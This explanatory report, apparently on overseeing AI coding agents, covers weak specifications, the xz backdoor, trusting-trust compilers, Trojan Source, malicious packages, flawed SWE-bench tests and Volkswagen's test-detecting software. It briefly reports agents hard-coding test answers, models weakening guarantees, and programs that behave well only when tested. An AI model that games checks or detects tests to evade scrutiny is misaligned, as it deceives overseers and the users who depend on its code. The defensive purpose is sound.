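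*DafnyCert* (2026) defines a specification as weak if two programs can satisfy it and still return different outputs for the same valid input. This leaves room for a backdoor, because a program could return the right answer normally and another permitted answer on a trigger. Weak specifications have turned up in serious software. Researchers who examined three verified distributed systems used a small patch to disable the protection against handling the same request twice, and the altered code still passed verification.

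A specification guarantees nothing if it assumes something impossible about the input. Any guarantee can then be proved, because no input meets the assumption. *KaPilot* (2026), a system that writes specifications for Rust code, detects such specifications by adding a guarantee that can never be true and checking whether the verifier accepts it.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show in *Verified but Vacuous* that a high verification rate can be misleading. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun a published method for generating Dafny programs on a standard set of simple coding tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 5.3% of those contained an `ensures` line, which states what a program's result must satisfy. Without one, Dafny checked basic matters, such as whether the program would stop, but not whether its answer was correct. The examples in the method's prompt had no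 `ensures` lines either, so Claude was not cheating by leaving them out.

Vempaty and colleagues' own system always links the proof to a separately written specification, but 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on two sets of Rust tasks. If the tests and the verification software are correct, the most likely explanation is a flawed specification, though a failed test doesn't prove this.

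The danger is greatest when the agent writes the specification as well as the program. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), Kimi K2.7 Code passed verification as often with its own specifications as with reference ones. But its own specifications covered far fewer of the requirements, and the share of tasks with both a valid proof and an adequate specification was 34 percentage points lower. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) found that models' specifications sometimes accept wrong outputs or reject correct ones, and are less reliable for harder problems.

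So the overseer should supply the specification, or at least read it closely, and stop the agent from changing it. Bursuc and colleagues had to block models from replacing a guarantee with one that is always true and from using a command that makes the verifier assume a contradiction. Even with these precautions, about 9% of the successful solutions they inspected had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications poorly translated from another language.

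Reading a specification is often easier than reading the program. De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification and having the model prove that its fast version always gives the same results. A general safety policy is easier still, because an overseer can write it once and apply it to every program. For an agent that checks travel expenses, the policy might allow it to read the expense database, write to one report and do nothing else.

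Even with such a policy, the report can be wrong if the specification doesn't state that only approved travel expenses count towards the budget. Anthropic's example program left that rule out, and a person writing the specification could forget it too. The agent could then prove that a wrong total meets the specification.

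## The xz backdoor: when the program that runs is not the source that was read

Reading a program's source, or proving something about it, helps only if the computer then runs that source and nothing else. But a C program goes through a compiler, a Python script needs an interpreter, and nearly every program uses packages, which are bundles of code written by other people. In 2024, an attack on XZ Utils, a set of free data-compression tools whose main source code looked harmless, exploited this gap between the source people read and the code that runs.

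### A helpful contributor

Many programs use XZ Utils through its compression library, liblzma. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) puts the number at nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two popular versions of Linux. Yet one volunteer had maintained XZ Utils since 2009, with a small community around him.

*Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reconstructs the attack from the project's records. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began submitting small improvements. In May and June 2022, other accounts, probably created for the purpose, pressed the maintainer to accept more help. Jia Tan gained permission to change the code that year, made a release in December, and did most of the maintenance in 2023. Much of this work was on documentation and translations, which attract little scrutiny.

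Some of the preparation looked like routine maintenance. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) reports that in July 2023, Jia Tan switched off one of the library's features in a public service that tests open-source software with random inputs. The backdoor later relied on that feature.

Jia Tan wrote more than 500 patches for various projects, but only eight recorded changes to XZ Utils, all in 2024, contained malicious code. A good record was therefore poor evidence that the next change was safe. Przymus and Durieux warn that language models could make such a record much easier to build.

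### What readers of the source could not see

Most of the backdoor was in the project's public repository, disguised as test data. Developers of a compression library need sample compressed files, including damaged ones, and people can't read such files as text. Two of the samples contained the hidden code, and no test in the first affected version used them.

Andres Freund explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that the part that activated this code was not in the repository. It was only in the release package, the archive that Linux distributions download and compile. An extra line in one of the package's build scripts started a hidden script, which extracted the code from the test files and added it to the library during compilation. Release packages normally differ a little from the repository because they include files that help others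 build the software, so a difference alone would not have looked suspicious.

Someone who read all the C code in the repository would have found an ordinary compression library. Even compiling the release package might have produced a clean library, because the hidden script acted only on a common type of Linux machine, with certain tools, while building a package for Debian or a Red Hat-style system. Freund thought the packaging condition was probably there to hinder investigators.

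The target was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to computers remotely. Debian and several other Linux distributions modify OpenSSH to work with systemd, the software that starts and stops background services, and systemd's library uses liblzma. The backdoor could therefore reach OpenSSH through liblzma, even though OpenSSH's own source doesn't use that library. It then replaced a function that checks digital signatures, which let an attacker run commands on the server without logging in (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024, *On the critical path to implant backdoors*).

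### A delay of half a second

Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test version of Debian were using a lot of processor time and that a tool for finding memory faults was reporting errors. He was not reviewing XZ Utils at the time. He timed a login attempt that was bound to fail at 0.299 seconds without the backdoored library and 0.807 seconds with it.

The delay disappeared when Freund started the login server by hand. The backdoor stayed inactive unless certain environment variables, which are settings a program inherits when it starts, met its conditions. It also detected some of the tools developers use to examine a running program. Freund brought the delay back by removing most of the variables. On his older machine, even asking the server for its help text took about half a second with the backdoor active and a hundredth of a second without. He then recorded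 the processor's path through the program in both conditions and looked for where the two paths diverged. The delay came from the backdoor searching through tables of the program's functions.

Jia Tan had already responded to the memory errors with a new release that supposedly fixed them. Freund thought these public "fixes" made it unlikely that an outsider had broken into the account. He disclosed the backdoor on 29 March 2024, when it had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux. Przymus and Durieux know of no case where anyone used it.

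Running the program exposed the backdoor that reviewers of the source had missed, but only because it caused a half-second delay and Freund was unusually curious about the cause. Examining the compiled library might also have exposed it. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 compared the backdoored library with an earlier version and correctly classified the changes as malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini classified them as benign based on its own summaries, although GPT-5 identified the attack from the same summaries. The attack may have been in both models' training data, and both had a clean version for comparison, which reviewers of a new program would not have.

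### A backdoor that no source file contains

The xz release package contained the malicious material, but forty years earlier Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, had described an attack that leaves no trace in any source file.

It depends on the fact that a C compiler is usually written in C, so developers build each new version with the previous one. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) starts with a harmless consequence. C programmers write `\v` for the vertical tab character, whose code is 11. To add support for `\v` to a compiler, a programmer puts the number 11 in the compiler's source and builds it. The new compiler translates `\v`, so the programmer can now replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. Every later version will still turn `\v` into 11, although the number no longer appears in the source.

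The attack passes on a backdoor in the same way:

1. The attacker changes the compiler so that whenever it compiles the system's login program, it adds a secret password. At this stage, anyone who reads the compiler's source can see the change.
2. The attacker adds a second change that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both changes into the new compiler.
3. The attacker builds and installs this compiler, then deletes both changes from its source.

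The source code of both the compiler and the login program is now clean. But the installed compiler still adds the password to every login program it builds and passes this behaviour on to every new compiler it builds, with "no trace in source anywhere". Thompson noted that he could have chosen any program that handles other programs, which would include the interpreter that runs an agent's script. He reportedly tried the attack inside his own organisation. According to the online notes *Trusting Trust*, a colleague there noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself.

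Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they didn't write entirely themselves. David Wheeler disagrees. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a test that uses a second, unrelated compiler. To check compiler A, an overseer first compiles A's source with the unrelated compiler. The result, B, has different machine instructions from A but should do the same job. The overseer then uses B to compile A's source again. If A has no backdoor, this second result should match A bit for bit, because A and B are two versions of the same program and should produce the same output from the same source. If A contains Thompson's backdoor and the unrelated compiler doesn't, the second result will differ from A.

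Wheeler tried this on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that had been deliberately corrupted. For the test to work, the compiler under test must always give the same output for the same input, and the second compiler must not contain a backdoor that affects the test. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt both compilers without knowing which second compiler the defender will choose. Passing the test proves only that a compiler matches its source, so someone still has to read that source to see whether it is safe.

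For software in general, the corresponding safeguard is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. If several organisations get the same file, an attacker can't have tampered with just one organisation's build. Przymus and Durieux include a greater emphasis on reproducible builds among the responses to the xz attack. However, the xz release package itself contained the backdoor, so everyone who compiled it under the right conditions would have reproduced the backdoor. Comparing the result with a build made from the repository under the same conditions would have revealed a difference.

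### Text that appears in a different order

Even if nobody has tampered with the compiler and the source is complete, the code on a reviewer's screen may differ from the code that is compiled. Unicode, the standard system for storing text, includes invisible characters that control whether text runs left to right, as in English, or right to left, as in Hebrew and Arabic. *Trojan Source*, by Boucher and Anderson, showed that an attacker can use these characters to display code in a different order from the one the compiler reads. Most compilers accept these characters inside comments and quoted text.

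In one of their Python examples, a function seems to take 50 from Alice's bank balance of 100. The word "return" appears to be part of the explanatory note at the top of the function, but Python reads it as an instruction to leave the function, so the subtraction never happens and the balance stays at 100. The code as displayed contains no fault, unlike the code in an Underhanded C Contest entry.

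Boucher and Anderson made the attack work in 12 languages. In October 2021, the code-sharing site GitHub displayed the misleading version in most browsers they tried, and so did several popular editors. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Trojan Source* (2021), which announced the attack, says that many compilers, editors and repositories added defences in the 99 days before publication. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that people who approve an agent's commands one at a time face the same danger, since the displayed command may not be the one that runs.

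A language model receives the characters in their stored order, so the display cannot mislead it in the same way. Hidden characters can still confuse models, though. The same researchers had earlier used them to disrupt machine translation and filters for abusive text.

Software can easily detect characters that change the direction of text and reject any file that contains them. A less strict rule rejects only the characters whose effect could extend beyond the comment or quotation they are in, so programmers can still write comments in Arabic. Neither rule catches letters that look alike. Boucher and Anderson wrote two functions that both appeared to be named `sayHello`, one with a Latin H and the other with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter. An overseer can prevent this by allowing only unaccented Latin letters in an agent's function and variable names.

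### What a reviewer has to fix

Agents mostly write short scripts that rely on a lot of other software. Suppose an agent submits this one for paying expense claims:

```python
import os, payroll
exec(open("rules.py").read())
if os.getenv("MODE") == "live":
    payroll.send(approve_claims())
```

The second line runs the contents of another file as code, and `approve_claims` is presumably defined there. The four lines do not determine which claims, if any, the script will pay. To predict that, the overseer has to establish five other things.

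| What to fix | How it can change the run | How to fix it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Installed packages | `payroll` may be another version, or another package with the same name | Require exact versions and check each file's hash, including packages that other packages need |
| Files the program reads | Editing `rules.py` can change which claims the script approves | Keep the reviewed copy and check its hash before the run |
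| Code generated or downloaded during the run | `exec` runs any code it receives | Forbid it, or hold the new code for review |
| Interpreter version | `print(3/2)` prints 1 in Python 2 and 1.5 in Python 3 | Supply the interpreter and prevent changes to it |
| Environment variables | `MODE` decides whether the script sends money, and other variables can change where Python looks for packages | Set the necessary variables and remove the rest |

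An overseer can do all this more easily than the maintainers of a Linux distribution can, by preparing a standard environment and using identical copies of it for the review and the run. But an agent with permission to install packages or edit files can change `payroll` with one command and leave the approved script untouched, so the review then has to cover everything the agent did in that environment. If the script calls a language model, the script's behaviour can still vary after all five items are fixed.

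Pinning a package, which means requiring an exact version, ensures that the package stays the same between review and run, but it also doesn't mean that anyone has read it. If an overseer had pinned a backdoored version of XZ Utils, every run would have included the backdoor.

### Packages that are malicious or do not exist

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded malicious versions of litellm, a Python package that connects programs to language models, to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. The AI company FutureSearch discovered this when one version crashed a machine running Cursor, a coding tool with AI agents. A plugin that gave Cursor's agents extra tools needed litellm but didn't specify a version. FutureSearch later explained that when Cursor started the plugin, an installer fetched the latest litellm, which was only minutes old.

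The package contained a file that ran every time Python started, even if the program never used litellm. Running `print(2 + 2)` in an environment with this package would have started the malware. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* reports that the malware stole passwords and access keys and sent them to an outside server. As with xz, reading the public repository would not have helped, because the repository had no matching release. The attackers were exposed by their own mistake, which made the malware keep starting copies of itself until the machine crashed. Pinning an earlier version would have prevented this infection.

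Agents can also request packages that don't exist, because language models sometimes invent plausible package names. An attacker can register such a name and wait for someone to install the package. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen described in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* how he had registered one of these names, `react-codeshift`, before an attacker could. The name already appeared in 237 GitHub projects, in instructions for agents to install it, and some agents were trying to. Eriksen works for a security company, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but he was reporting downloads of his own empty package.

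Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each and checked the package names in their answers against the public collections for Python and JavaScript. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were of packages that did not exist when the model answered. An earlier study of 2024 models found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The best models have therefore improved little, while the one open model in the new study has caught up with the commercial ones.

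All five models invented 104 names in common, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' models. Such attacks seem rare so far. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that attackers had previously used to distribute malware, which has since been removed. Churilov did not test agents that can search for a package before installing it, and they may make fewer mistakes.

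But checking that a package exists is not enough. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) found that half of the wrong names its detector flagged already belonged to real packages, typically poor imitations of well-known ones. A list of approved packages would exclude both imitations and invented names, but litellm and XZ Utils would probably have been on it. Waiting a week before accepting any new version would probably have kept out the malicious litellm, but it would not have stopped the xz backdoor, which had been public for nearly five weeks when Freund found it.

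## SWE-bench: wrong programs that passed their tests

Once an overseer has fixed which packages, files and interpreter a program will use, trial runs give evidence about the same code that will run later. Tests are the simplest kind of trial run and the most common form of dynamic analysis. They can check thousands of programs without anyone reading the code.

SWE-bench, a collection of programming tasks from real software projects, uses tests in this way to grade agents. For years, AI companies reported scores on one version of it as a standard measure of programming ability. Researchers have since checked many of the test results and found both wrong programs that passed and correct programs that failed.

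### How SWE-bench decides that a problem is solved

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects. Each problem comes from an issue (a user's bug report or feature request) that the developers resolved by accepting a patch (a set of changes to the code). The agent gets the text of the issue and the project as it was before the fix, on average 438,000 lines of code, and has to write its own patch.

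To count as a solution, the patch has to pass every test in two groups, which the agent doesn't see. The tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. The tests in the second group, typically about 50, pass both before and after the fix and should reveal damage to other features.

Some of the original problems were unfair, so software engineers reviewed 1,699 of them in 2024 and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). But the tests still came from the projects' developers, who had written them to check their own patches, not to distinguish every correct patch from every incorrect one.

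### Patches that passed but were wrong

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches from three agents that had officially solved between 53% and 62% of SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark ran only the test files that the developers had changed along with their fix, so the researchers ran all of each project's other tests. On average, 7.8% of the patches that the benchmark had accepted failed a test that the developers' patch passed.

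To find errors that no existing test would catch, they built PatchDiff, which has a language model look for a test that separates the agent's patch from the developers' patch:

1. The software runs the existing tests with each patch and records the function calls, to find functions that lead to the changed code.
2. A model receives both patches, the surrounding code and examples of these calls. It writes tests that should pass with one patch and fail with the other.
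3. If a test fails with both patches, the model gets the error messages and tries to repair the test.
4. The software runs each test 20 times with each patch. It keeps a test only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

One task came from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. When users switched off automatic evaluation, SymPy failed to create even an ordinary point such as (1, 2) and gave an error about imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. The false error disappeared and the tests passed. PatchDiff then produced a test that tries to create a point with an imaginary coordinate. SymPy correctly rejects this point under the developers' patch but accepts it under the agent's.

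PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches that had passed. Different behaviour may still be correct, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four correct. They could not decide about the other 51, because the issues did not specify the details on which the patches differed. Half of the wrong patches passed every test the developers had written. Wang and colleagues estimate from this sample that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, and that this raised the agents' scores by about 6 points.

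Later work found more errors by adding more tests. *UTBoost* (2025) reports 169 patches that had wrongly passed SWE-bench Verified, and correcting the scores changed 24.4% of the rankings. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents and rejected 19.8% of them. The top agent fell to fifth place, with its score dropping from 78.8% to 62.2%.

In one task from the web framework Django, the agent had to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can only hold text. The original test tried only one password, "secret". The new tests caught twenty-five patches that had passed the original test but would fail if the password were stored as a number.

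The 19.8% probably includes some patches that did everything their issues required, and it is debatable whether those should be called wrong. In the password example, the issue as Yu and colleagues summarise it does not mention numeric passwords, and the new test's requirement for them comes from the developers' patch. Yu and colleagues also had to correct their own tests in 53 of the 500 tasks, because the tests required details of the developers' solution.

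### Tests compared with review by people

A patch can also work correctly and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small trial in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the patches, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to use. Only one of the four had a fault in its main function. The other three had problems such as poor documentation or too few tests of their own.

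A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used the projects' own maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human-written patches, so METR treated 68% as the highest rate an agent could expect. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests.

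Some of these patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, but others only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. The agents also could not respond to criticism, as human contributors normally can. The result is therefore a poor estimate of how many patches compute the wrong thing. It does show that maintainers expect many things from a patch that the tests don't check. Some of these matter for oversight, because badly written code makes later faults harder to spot.

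### Tests that rejected correct patches

Tests can also be too demanding. OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 problems (59.4%). This share does not apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI had selected problems that a strong model often failed, but those 82 problems alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

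In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One task was to make a tool that draws diagrams of programs use type information. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a patch that solved the problem under another function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, the developers had fixed three issues in a SymPy function with one patch, but the task described only the third.

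OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249. Some of these tasks raise scores because their tests are so weak that incomplete patches pass. The forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

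METR found valid patches that failed the tests far less often than OpenAI did. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches for METR that had failed the tests on SWE-bench Verified, and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues. The maintainers may have been stricter, since they also rejected many patches that passed. OpenAI also looked only at problems that o3 kept failing. For an overseer, wrongly rejecting a patch is usually less serious than wrongly accepting one, because someone can look at a rejected patch again but nobody has a reason to recheck one that passed. But if a developer uses such tests to train a model, the model gets no reward for a correct solution and may learn to guess what the tests require.

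### Coverage, fuzzing, properties and comparison

Fixed tests check only the examples that somebody thought of. Four common methods go further, and a small function with one fault shows how they differ. The function calculates how many pages a website needs for a list of search results:

```python
def pages(items, per_page):
    if items == 0:
        return 0
    return items // per_page + 1
```

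The operator `//` divides and rounds down. Suppose two tests check that 5 items at 10 per page need 1 page and that 25 items need 3. The function passes both tests. It is wrong only when the last page is exactly full. For 20 items it returns 3, and the third page is empty.

| Method | How it works | Result for `pages` | Finds the fault? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage measurement | Records which lines ran during the tests | `return 0` never ran | No |
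| Fuzzing | Tries huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes | Crash when `per_page` is 0 | No |
| Property-based testing | Generates inputs and checks every result against a general rule | 1 item at 1 per page gives 2 pages | Yes, with a good rule |
| Differential testing | Runs two programs that should agree and looks for different results | The two disagree about 20 items | Yes, if the other program is right |

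After the coverage measurement, a tester would add a test with no items. Every line would then have run and every test would pass, but the fault would remain. The earlier tests had already run the faulty line, but not with a number that exposes the fault.

Coverage is still useful against some backdoors. It would show that the secret-note branch in the expense checker never ran, and a reviewer could ask what the branch is for. But it would not expose Thomas Read's backdoored formula, every part of which runs.

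Yu and colleagues measured how much coverage helped on SWE-bench Verified. Their first set of new tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that had not run raised this only to 198. They then had a model write plausible but wrong patches and added tests to reject them, which raised the number to 251. This is a form of mutation testing, which plants faults in a program to check whether its tests detect them.

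Fuzzing works well when a fault causes an obvious failure, such as a crash or a memory error. The public service where Jia Tan switched off a feature of XZ Utils uses fuzzing to test software. But a program that calculates the wrong number of pages doesn't crash. Fuzzing does find a crash when the program divides by zero, but that may not matter, because no website would ask for pages that hold 0 items.

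For property-based testing, somebody has to write a rule that holds for every correct result. Here the items must fit on the pages, and they must not fit on one page fewer. If `p` is the result and both inputs are at least 1, the rule is:

```python
(p - 1) * per_page < items <= p * per_page
```

At 10 items per page, one list length in ten breaks this rule, so 50 random lengths would almost certainly include one. Most tools then search for the simplest input that fails, which produces the table's example of a single item. Like a specification that requires too little, a test of only the second half of the rule would miss the bug, because the function always returns enough pages.

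Differential testing needs no rule, only a second program. PatchDiff uses the developers' patch. For new code, a slow and simple version may be easy to write:

```python
def slow_pages(items, per_page):
    count = 0
    while items > 0:
        items, count = items - per_page, count + 1
    return count
```

This version removes one page of items at a time until none are left. It returns the same result as `pages` for 5 and 25 items but not for 10, 20 or 30. A difference shows only that at least one of the programs is wrong. If the same agent wrote both, they could contain the same mistake and return the same results for every input.

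### Who should write the tests

Many coding agents write tests for their own programs. But if an agent wrongly believes that 20 items need 3 pages, it will write a test with 3 as the correct answer. The faulty program then passes, even on the exact input that should expose its fault.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how often this happens. They had five models write solutions to tasks from three standard sets, and kept faulty solutions that passed at least half of the reference tests. Each model then wrote tests, either in the same conversation as the faulty code or in a new one with only the task description. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

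Tests that the models wrote after seeing the code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the description alone detected 25%. Both kinds ran more than 95% of the lines on average, so coverage does not explain the difference. The tests written from the description often tried fewer of the inputs that expose a fault, but they were more likely to specify the correct output. Asking the models to reason first did not remove the gap, and giving them the description along with the code did not remove it either, because they then seemed to rely mainly on the code.

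The same model wrote the tests in both cases, so an overseer can get part of the benefit by starting a new conversation. But tests written from the description alone still missed three quarters of the faults. A different model might misread the description in different ways, although Konstantinou and colleagues did not test that combination. For important programs, a person should at least check the expected answers.

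Letting an agent read the tests creates another problem, because it can write code that passes them without solving the general problem. The function that always returns 35 is an example, and many agents in ImpossibleBench did the same. Hiding the tests forces the agent to solve the general problem or guess, which prevents hard-coded answers as long as the agent can't find the tests elsewhere or learn their contents from repeated attempts.

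Tests are difficult to hide on a public benchmark. METR had to exclude several runs in which Claude found the developers' solution on GitHub. Models may also remember solutions from their training. The tests for one Django task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, and that "hidden tests will check new behavior". OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

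An overseer with private tasks avoids most of this. The overseer can have a person or a separate model write the tests from the task description before the agent starts, keep the tests where the agent can't read or change them, and run them on a clean copy of the finished program. The agent can still write its own tests to catch small mistakes. Hidden tests also have to be fair, or they will reject good work for using the wrong function name. Rules like the one for `pages` help because they describe the result and let the agent choose how to produce it.

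### What a passed test proves

A passed test proves that the program gave an acceptable result for one input, under the conditions of that run and by the standard of that test. Sometimes a tester can try every input that matters. If a website never shows more than 1,000 items or more than 100 per page, there are about 100,000 combinations. A computer can check them all quickly, and passing every check would be as good as a proof for that website. But a program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, far too many to try.

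If a program passes 3,000 tests on randomly chosen inputs, an overseer can be about 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than one in a thousand inputs chosen the same way. This gives some reassurance about accidental faults that affect many inputs, but almost none about a backdoor with a secret trigger, such as the 20-letter note. The estimate doesn't apply if users send kinds of input that the tester didn't generate, such as passwords stored as numbers.

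Even for inputs the tester tried, the conclusion holds only if the program behaves the same way in normal use. A program can read the date, the computer's name or the settings it inherits, as the xz backdoor did, and behave well only when these suggest that someone is testing it.

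## Volkswagen's emissions software: a program that recognised the test

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that kept pollution within the legal limit in official tests but not in ordinary driving. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's web page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The case is unusually well documented because one group of researchers measured the cars' emissions, another examined the software, and Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty.

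### What the software controlled

Diesel engines produce both soot and nitrogen oxides, and reducing one can increase the other. A computer called the engine control unit manages this balance. It reads sensors for temperature, air pressure, speed and pedal position, then sets the timing of fuel injection and the amount of exhaust that goes back through the engine. In some cars, it also controls how much urea enters the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides.

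Sending more exhaust back through the engine reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which clogs the filter that traps it. According to a legal complaint cited in *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017), Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, although the law required 120,000. Volkswagen therefore had a reason to run the engine cleanly as little as possible.

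Bosch made the control unit and wrote its software. Carmakers adjusted the software for each vehicle model by changing stored numbers, and Contag and colleagues found no evidence that the carmakers wrote any of the code.

### How the software recognised a test

In an official test, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published speed profile. The main US profile lasts 31 minutes and covers 17.8 kilometres. Because the profile is published, anyone can repeat the test under the same conditions, but carmakers also know exactly what their software would have to recognise.

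When the engine started, Volkswagen's software checked that temperatures and air pressure were within certain ranges, as they also were on most ordinary journeys. It then compared the distance driven with the time elapsed. For each test profile, it stored two curves giving the shortest and longest distance that a car following the profile could have covered at each moment. If the curves allowed between 4 and 5 kilometres after ten minutes, for example, and the car had covered 12, the software ruled out that profile for the rest of the journey. Once it had ruled out every profile, it switched to the settings for ordinary driving.

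The software did not have to recognise tests accurately. If an ordinary journey resembled a test, the car ran cleanly for longer. Volkswagen only had to prevent the car from switching to its dirty settings during a test.

In 2014, some versions of the software began checking whether the steering wheel was being turned, which a driver hardly needs to do when a car is tested on rollers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* says engineers wanted the software to recognise tests more precisely because they believed parts were failing from too much time in the clean mode. Volkswagen employees falsely told regulators that the update was meant to improve durability and emissions.

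Other carmakers relied on simpler signs of a test. In the early 1990s, official tests took place with the air conditioning off, and some Cadillacs changed their fuel mixture when it was on, which raised carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. Contag and colleagues also found a timer in the software of the Fiat 500X. After 26 minutes and 40 seconds, when a laboratory test would be over, the car cleaned its nitrogen oxide trap less often. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars could detect a laboratory test, but the timer worked without detecting one.

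### Three cars on the road

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports the emissions of three diesel vehicles driven on five routes in California. The West Virginia University team measured them with portable equipment carried in the vehicles. Two of the vehicles also went through the official test at a state laboratory. The table compares their nitrogen oxide emissions with the legal limit.

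| Vehicle | Official test | On the road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Less than half the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not part of the laboratory tests | Within the limit, except about 10 times the limit on a hilly route |

The report did not name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two high emitters as Volkswagens. Slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the project award at only about $69,000.

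These measurements showed a large difference but not its cause. Vehicle C also exceeded the limit on hills, and vehicle A emitted more while burning soot out of its filter. On a long drive to Washington State, vehicle B averaged about six times the limit, but stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour. The researchers warned against applying their results to other vehicles.

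Volkswagen took advantage of this uncertainty. California's regulator tested the cars itself and asked the company increasingly specific questions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen employees spent more than 18 months supplying data and presentations that made the problem look like an innocent technical fault. Volkswagen at first denied using the software but admitted it in September 2015, the Los Angeles Times (2017) reports.

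Besides passing emissions tests, carmakers had to describe and justify every feature that used readings such as speed or temperature to change the emission controls, according to Volkswagen's plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice. Volkswagen hid the software instead. A similar rule for coding agents could be evaded in the same way unless someone compared each declaration with the code.

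### Finding the code

To learn how the software worked, Contag and colleagues obtained copies from Volkswagen's website for repair shops and from enthusiasts who modify their cars. The enthusiasts also traded technical documents that carried Bosch's copyright notice. The researchers could not be certain that these documents were authentic, but the parts they checked matched the code.

One of these documents has 8,771 pages. The logic that recognises a test is on page 3,102, where it is called the "acoustic condition". A reviewer who suspected nothing could easily have overlooked it. The researchers knew that Volkswagen had cheated, and one of them, Felix Domke, had already studied the software of one model.

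They then built a program called CurveDiff to search other versions by static analysis. Bosch's software has a standard function that reads a value from a stored curve. CurveDiff looks for two calls to this function that take the same elapsed time but different curves, and whose results are the upper and lower limits for the same number. It extracts the curves and compares them with the official test profiles.

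The researchers ran CurveDiff on 963 versions and completed the analysis for 924. It flagged 406 of these (44%) as containing a possible defeat device, the legal term for software or equipment that weakens emission controls in normal use. In 333 of them, at least one pair of curves was active. In the rest, the curves held values that no journey could match, which switched the recognition off. A car's behaviour therefore depended on the stored values as well as the code.

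The average analysis took less than two minutes, at least a hundred times faster than testing a car on rollers. The researchers chose static analysis because they had no easy way to run the software outside a car. They checked some of the flagged versions by hand but did not report a false-alarm rate. CurveDiff finds only software that compares a journey with curves, so it would miss Fiat's timer.

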